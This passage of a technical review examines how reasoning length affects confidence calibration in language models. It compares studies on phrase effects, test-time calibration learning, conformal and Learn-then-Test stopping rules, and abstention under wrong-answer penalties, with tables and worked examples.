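Podolak and Verma, like Yoon and colleagues, lengthened traces by inserting "Wait", which assumes that the word itself does not affect confidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. They studied nine open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and measured answer-token probability instead of stated confidence. After each trace, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability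 of each option. They then used regression to find which phrases in the trace predicted a high probability for the chosen option.

Many of these phrases express hesitation. For the distilled Qwen model, phrases containing "perhaps" or "wait" often accompanied higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes often accompanied lower confidence. For the distilled Llama model, "wait perhaps" also predicted high confidence.

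This correlation could arise because certain questions produce both the phrases and the confidence. Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence and, in a separate run, to use such phrases. The table shows the results for the six reasoning models.

| Model | ECE, normal | ECE, avoiding | ECE, using | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, avoiding | Accuracy, using |
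|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% | 25.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

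Ozaki and colleagues conclude that suppressing the phrases improves calibration without reducing accuracy, but R1-Distill-Llama, which had the largest fall in ECE, also fell to about chance accuracy, and its Brier score worsened from 0.615 to 0.769. For R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3, telling the model to use the phrases lowered ECE about as much as telling it to avoid them. The experiment therefore shows that instructions about wording can change confidence. It doesn't show that these particular phrases cause overconfidence. Extending a trace with "Wait" changes its wording as well as its length.

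Scores based on the token probabilities of the whole trace depend more directly on wording. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, point out that such scores are sensitive to length and verbosity because predictable filler can dominate the average. If 100 tokens of a solution have an average probability of 0.70 and the model adds 100 tokens of stock phrases at 0.99, the average rises to 0.845, although the answer is no more likely to be right. Mao and colleagues instead track how confidence changes from one step to the next. They found similar patterns in wrong solutions across different kinds of task, while the patterns in right solutions varied more.

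### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree even when they compare the same models. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using stated confidence on factual questions, and reached opposite conclusions. The next table helps show where their results differ. Its last column estimates each model's average confidence by adding its ECE to its accuracy, which would be exact if the model were overconfident at every confidence level. For Zeng and colleagues, the factual questions are those that all models of the same size attempted.

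| Study | Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | AIME | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 0.752 | 84.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues | AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 89.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Factual | Qwen2.5-32B | 17.4% | 0.591 | 76.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Factual | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 81.5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Factual | DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77.1% |
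| Zeng and colleagues | Factual | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 51.7% | 0.297 | 81.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.1% | 0.195 | 68.6% |

On the AIME problems, the distilled model's ECE was about 0.51 lower than the ordinary model's, entirely because its accuracy was higher. It was also slightly more confident. With the ordinary model's average confidence, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have been even smaller. Mei and colleagues saw the same mechanism across question sets. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, ECE and accuracy had a correlation of almost exactly −1, as expected when a model's stated confidence is about equally high on every question. Longer reasoning can't lower ECE in this way where it can't raise accuracy, as with the small models on the hard factual questions.

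For DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, more than half of the improvement in calibration on factual questions came from lower confidence. Its average confidence was about 11 points lower than V3's, and its accuracy was 7 points higher.

How the model is asked for its confidence probably matters as well. R1-Distill-Qwen was more confident on Zeng and colleagues' factual questions than on NonambigQA, although it got far fewer of the factual questions right. Yoon and colleagues had it assess its confidence in a separate step, then choose among ten labelled levels. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, and their prompt included a sample reply with 80% confidence. The models may have anchored on that figure, which is close to many of the averages in the table. When Yoon and colleagues removed the separate assessment, calibration changed only a little, so that step alone can't explain the difference.

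The studies also tested different ranges of reasoning budgets. Podolak and Verma found the biggest gains between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens. Yoon and colleagues found improvement up to the natural end of the trace and no reliable gain after it. Mei and colleagues started from a setting that already included some reasoning. These results are compatible if early reasoning helps the model judge whether rival answers are plausible, while later reasoning mostly builds on the answer it has chosen. With more reasoning, the model can still find an error in a derivation, but it can only add arguments for a guess about an obscure date. This would explain why high effort helped on GPQA and hurt on SimpleQA. Building on a chosen answer also resembles the predictable drift that He and colleagues found using the martingale condition.

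Finally, reasoning affects each measure of confidence differently. Once a trace ends with "so it must be B", the token B is almost certain to follow whether or not the argument was sound, so answer-token probability tends towards 1. This may be why, in the earlier tests on images, reasoning usually hurt the calibration of answer-token probability but helped that of agreement between separate traces. Stated confidence can reflect doubts within a trace, but the model has to learn to do this, and even with CALIBER it learned this only partly.

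To isolate the effect of computation, an experiment has to vary one model's budget while keeping the weights, the questions, the prompt and the method of measuring confidence the same. Mei and colleagues, who varied effort settings, and Podolak and Verma, who varied budgets, come closest to this. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one changes the weights as well. Comparing a model's long traces with its short ones is also misleading, because models write more on harder questions. Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower confidence. ECE was stable up to 10,000 tokens and then rose modestly for the small models, but this doesn't show what would happen if a model wrote more or less on the same question.

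Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead if it uses the wrong measure. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence and gets 50%, 70% and 85% of its answers right at three increasing budgets. Its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.05, and its Brier score from 0.41 to 0.25 to 0.13. Both improve only because accuracy rises toward the fixed confidence, and AUROC stays at 0.5. An experimenter could detect this by recalibrating the model separately at each budget and comparing its Brier score with that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, which would score 0.25, 0.21 and 0.13 here. If the recalibrated confidence does no better than the constant, longer reasoning has improved the answers without making the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

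### Test-time calibration learning

It is also possible to spend the computation on changing the weights. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, propose test-time calibration learning, which trains a model on the very questions it has to answer, without the correct answers. The model is therefore not fixed until this training ends. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers each question 32 times at temperature 0.7, each time with a reasoning trace and a stated confidence.
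2. The most common answer stands in for the correct one. A reply earns 1 if it gives this answer and 0 otherwise.
3. The share of replies that give a particular answer becomes the target for the confidence in that answer. The reply loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and this target.
4. Reinforcement learning applies the reward for the answer only to the trace and the answer, and the penalty for the confidence only to the tokens that state it.

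For example, if 20 of the 32 replies give the same answer, the target for that answer is 0.625. A reply that gives that answer with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.076.

Training a model on its own majority answers can create a feedback loop. As the replies become more alike, the targets rise, and the model could end up repeating one wrong answer with full confidence. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues store the shares from the original model and replace only 1% of the stored value after each pass through the questions. After ten passes, about 90% of each target still comes from the original shares, so the model learns to state roughly the agreement that its original version would have shown.

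The table gives results for Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off. Zhang and colleagues trained it separately on each set of questions and tested it on the same set.

| Questions | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.6%, 86.6% | 0.155, 0.029 | 0.670, 0.866 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.4%, 28.3% | 0.739, 0.065 | 0.652, 0.856 |
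| AIME 2025 | 16.3%, 20.4% | 0.807, 0.261 | 0.692, 0.878 |
| SimpleQA | 1.4%, 2.4% | 0.912, 0.081 | 0.481, 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 15.6%, 17.0% | 0.789, 0.257 | 0.660, 0.766 |

Averaged over three models and eight sets of questions, ECE fell by 71% and accuracy rose by 40%, both relative to their starting values. The relative gain in accuracy is high in large part because accuracy started very low on some sets, such as SimpleQA. Always stating 2% confidence on SimpleQA would have given a lower ECE than the method's 0.081, but the rise in AUROC shows that the model's confidence had become informative. The method also helped models already trained with RLCR on mathematics problems when they were tested on factual questions. For Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ECE fell from 0.730 to 0.290.

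When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B's confidence towards the soft target, the share of replies that gave each answer, its ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.065. When they trained it towards 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others, the ECE was 0.595. Training with correct answers would still improve calibration more. Over four sets of mathematics problems, the average ECE was 0.112 with the new method and 0.028 with RLCR trained on the test questions and their answers.

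Zhang and colleagues prove that their average confidence penalty differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average distance between agreement and the true probability of being right. Both penalties lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and the bound adds no information once ε reaches 0.5. This can happen when a model keeps repeating its mistakes.

Each training pass over the 500 problems in MATH-500 requires 16,000 replies, or 32 per problem, in addition to the computation for updating the weights. After training, the model gives a usable confidence with a single reply. However, the agreement among 32 replies to a question can also be used as a confidence without any training. The main comparison omits this method, though it includes four others that need no correct answers, such as asking the model whether its answer is true. It therefore doesn't show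 how much of the improvement in calibration comes from the training and how much was already available from the samples.

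## Using confidence to decide when to stop computing

Reliable confidence can also save computation. Suppose a system has 1,600 samples for 100 questions, or 16 each. If it can reliably stop after two samples on 70 of the questions, it uses only 140 samples on them and has 1,460 left for the other 30, or nearly 49 each. A system can likewise end an easy reasoning trace early and let a hard one continue. For this to work, the confidence has to be right when the system stops, which is a stricter requirement than being right after any fixed amount of computation.

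### How stopping can spoil calibration

Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a system can run two independent checks on each claim. Each check is right 80% of the time, so a claim that passes one check has a 0.8 probability of being true. If a claim passes the first check, the system stops and reports 0.8. Otherwise it runs the second check and reports 0.8 if the claim passes or 0.2 if it fails, ignoring the first result.

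| First check | Second check | Share of claims | Share true | Report if it forgets | Report if it uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Not run | 50% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Negative | Positive | 16% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Negative | Negative | 34% | 6% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The forgetful system reports 0.8 confidence on 66 of every 100 claims, but only 48 of those 66 (73%) are true. If it kept checking until it got a positive result, up to ten times, the share of true claims would fall to 53%, because most false claims would eventually pass a check. Its Brier score is 0.16 with or without the second check, while a system that uses both results scores 0.14.

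Each check is perfectly calibrated on its own. Over all claims, 80% of those that pass the second check are true. But the system runs the second check only on claims that failed the first, and among these, 50% of those that pass are true. The system uses the first check's result to decide whether to continue, but doesn't account for that result in the final probability.

A probability that uses everything computed so far avoids this problem. Let p be the probability that the claim is true given the full record of results. The system decides whether to stop from that same record, so among claims with identical records it either stops on all or continues on all. Stopping therefore can't favour false claims over true ones in any way that p doesn't already take into account, and a share p of the claims that stop with probability p are true. (Such probabilities also satisfy the martingale condition.)

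Language models seldom have such a probability. The alternative is to recalibrate the whole procedure, including its stopping rule, as one predictor. For the forgetful system, this would replace 0.8 with 0.73. The correction holds only for that stopping rule and for similar claims.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The methods for ending a reasoning trace use ideas from conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs held-out calibration questions with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of these questions, and an answer's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it. For the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score among the 99 right answers. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability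 of at least 0.15.

If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The formal condition for this guarantee is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the questions is equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be large.

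The 90% is an average over questions. If easy and hard questions were equally common, the sets could contain the right answer for every easy question but only 80% of the hard ones. A user can't tell from the guarantee which kind of question she has asked.

A related method, Learn-then-Test, chooses a threshold for a decision rule. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, apply it to stopping as follows:

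1. List possible thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
2. Run the complete procedure at each threshold on n calibration questions and count the errors, the cases where it stopped too early.
3. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were δ, the highest rate one will accept. If this probability is at most ε, the threshold passes.
4. Go down the list until a threshold fails, and use the last one that passed.

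With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a threshold passes with at most 4 errors on 100 questions, or 84 on 1,000. More calibration data therefore allows earlier stopping. To end up with an unacceptable threshold, the procedure would have to pass the first unacceptable one on the list, and the chance of that is at most ε. The result is

Pr(error rate ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over the choice of calibration questions. This too covers an average error rate, not each question.

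### Thought calibration

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Learn-then-Test to set a threshold for ending a reasoning trace. The method divides the trace into steps, averages the model's last-layer activations over each step, and feeds the averages to a linear probe. It then smooths the probe's output over ten steps, and the model stops reasoning and answers once the smoothed output reaches the threshold.

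They tried three targets for the probe: whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now, whether it would give the same answer as at the end of the full trace, and whether the current step attempts an answer without adding anything new. Predicting correctness requires an answer key and gives no reason to stop on a question the model will never solve. Predicting consistency needs no key, and it lets the system stop on such questions because their answers also stop changing. However, the guarantee covers only agreement with the full trace, whose answer may be wrong.

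In one example, the consistency probe gave 0.72 when the model first reached the right answer, at step 38 of 48. The model then went back over its calculation, and the probe's output fell to 0.48 before rising to 0.99 at step 41, when the model reached the same answer again.

Wu and colleagues trained the probes on 500 mathematics and science problems, chose thresholds on 450 more and tested on 50. On three open models, the method cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. It cut them by at most 20% on three other sets of questions, and on MATH-500 it only matched a fixed limit on trace length. The correctness probe was overconfident, partly because the test included problems the model couldn't solve. The consistency probe mostly stayed within its target error rate, but 50 questions are too few to confirm this, because a true error rate of 10% would typically be measured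 as anywhere between 6% and 14%.

### A calibrator that adapts to each question

A fixed probe applies the same weights to every trace, although traces differ in style and some models sound sure of themselves from the start. Online Reasoning Calibration, from an overlapping group at MIT, changes the probe's weights while it reads. The language model itself stays fixed. At each step the probe computes a score s from the activations φ. If s reaches the threshold, the system stops. If not, it assumes that the answer isn't right yet and adjusts the probe to reduce the Brier penalty (s − 0)². In the simplest version, this lowers the next step's logit by

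2η · s²(1 − s) · (φ · φ′)

where φ′ are the next step's activations and η sets the size of the adjustment. The product φ · φ′ is large when the two steps resemble each other. The probe thus becomes more sceptical of steps like those it has already passed over, and a later step has to look different to trigger a stop. Training on other problems sets the starting weights so that these adjustments help.

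The assumption that every earlier answer was wrong is crude, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because Zhou and colleagues run Learn-then-Test on the complete procedure, including the adjustments, so the threshold accounts for their effects. They used 3,000 mostly mathematical problems for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with δ = 0.1. The table compares the simplest version with a fixed probe like that of Wu and colleagues, both trained on correct answers.

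| Test problems | Steps saved, fixed | Errors, fixed | Steps saved, adaptive | Errors, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 38.0% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 2.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 15.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.3% | 27.0% | 71.5% | 30.0% |

A version that first projects the activations into a smaller space saved 67.0% on MATH-500. On problems like those in training, both error rates are slightly above 10%, but the excess is small enough to be due to chance. On MATH-500, the fixed probe stopped much later than it needed to, and the adaptive probe avoided much of that wasted computation.

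The questions in GPQA differ from those in the calibration set, and error rates there ranged from 21% to 33% across all versions, two to three times the target. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over, although Zhou and colleagues present the method as robust to such shifts. The method's savings do carry over better than the fixed probe's.

The error rate also understates how often the model would answer wrongly. Zhou and colleagues exclude problems that the model never solves, since it would be wrong on those wherever it stopped. If full traces solve 60 of 100 problems, an error rate of 10% leaves 54 right answers, not 90. They also count a stop as correct if the trace has already reached the right answer, even if the model has since abandoned it. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, while the probe read the activations of other models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, so the experiment measures where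 one could have cut finished traces.

A system can decide when to stop without calibration questions, but the guarantee is weaker. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, imagine a bettor who starts with 1 unit of wealth and wins when the model's intermediate answers become more stable than their recent average. The system ends the trace when her wealth reaches 20. If there is no real trend, she can't expect to gain, so the chance that she ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, she could expect to gain by stopping at 20. This bound, Ville's inequality, holds however often the system looks and whenever it stops.

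Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound limits false alarms about the trend but not wrong answers. A model can settle firmly on a mistake. They compared the betting rule with *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which uses labelled problems to set its thresholds, on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. With at most half of the tokens, the betting rule reached 56.7% accuracy and the best version of Conformal Thinking reached 54.5%. Full traces reached 72.6%, so halving the computation substantially reduced accuracy on these problems.

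### Stopping repeated sampling

Answer agreement is a useful confidence for deciding when to stop sampling, but by the time one has measured it, one has already paid for the samples. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, train a model to predict it from a single reply. *CaTS*, presented at a conference in 2026, is apparently a later version of the same work. The method works as follows:

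1. Sample several replies to each training question. After each one, ask the model whether the answer is correct and take the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.
2. For each answer, add up the confidences of the replies that give it and divide by the total for all replies. If three replies say 12, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one says 15 with 0.6, the answer 12 gets 2.4/3.0 = 0.8.
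3. Train the model so that its probability of "Yes" matches these figures, and also train it on its own high-scoring replies.
4. On a new question, sample one reply at a time and stop at the first whose confidence reaches a threshold.

No step requires knowing the correct answers, and asking for the confidence takes about as much computation as generating ten extra tokens. However, the method does not guarantee a limit on the error rate.

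Training lowered the ECE on GSM8K from 0.137 to 0.038 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.874 to 0.169 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B answered 89% of the problems correctly, so before training it must have been extremely underconfident, giving "Yes" almost no probability.

The evidence that the confidence improves stopping is weaker. On MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, Llama reached 83.6% accuracy with early stopping and an average of 16 replies. Drawing 16 replies every time and keeping the most confident gave 81.0%. Early stopping still reached 83.4% with confidences from the untrained model, so better calibration added only 0.2 points. The later version reports a gain from 73.7% to 83.6%, which is larger only because the baseline is lower. Early stopping also has the same accuracy as a confidence-weighted vote in eight of nine comparisons. Two rules this different should rarely give identical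 results, so the table may not show the effect of stopping at all. At small budgets, early stopping did worse than keeping the most confident reply, because a low threshold accepted poor answers.

The stopping rule also resembles the forgetful system, since it ignores the replies it has rejected. Suppose the model can't solve a question, and each wrong reply has a 10% chance of passing the threshold. Over 16 replies, the chance that at least one passes is 81%. The published calibration errors don't measure how often the reply that ends the sampling is right. A weighted vote uses all the replies, and *Certified Self-Consistency* proposes a rule for ending a vote, with bounds that hold at any stopping point. The rule doesn't check replies against known correct answers, so it can't certify that the winning answer is right.

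### When the system may decline to answer

A model may still have low confidence in its answer when its compute budget runs out, and in many settings it can then decline to answer. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested whether longer reasoning helps when a model has this option. They gave two open reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. The models answered only if the answer-token probability exceeded a threshold, set at 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

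With no confidence threshold, accuracy rose with the compute budget. With a threshold of 0.95, the models answered few problems on small budgets but got nearly all of those right. On larger budgets they answered more problems, but their accuracy on those they answered sometimes fell. Their average confidence in correct answers rose with the budget, even as they got more problems right.

Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on the penalty for a mistake. Jurayj and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer, and a penalty of 0, 1 or 20 points for a wrong answer. The next table uses invented figures to show the effect.

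| Budget | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Large | 17 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 14 | −43 |

The larger budget is much better when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 or 1, but far worse when it is 20. The problem is the threshold for answering, not the reasoning. As with the exam penalties described earlier, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is high enough, which means above 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and above 0.95 for a penalty of 20. With calibrated confidences and the matching threshold, the system's answers would be worth giving on average at any budget. Three mistakes in twenty answers with confidence above 0.95 would suggest overconfidence.

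In the experiment, a confidence threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores when a wrong answer lost 1 point. The two models improved about equally with longer reasoning when they had to answer every question, but with the threshold R1-Distill-Qwen did substantially better at large compute budgets, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The test had only 30 problems, so a few answers could change the comparison, and the scores don't penalize computation.
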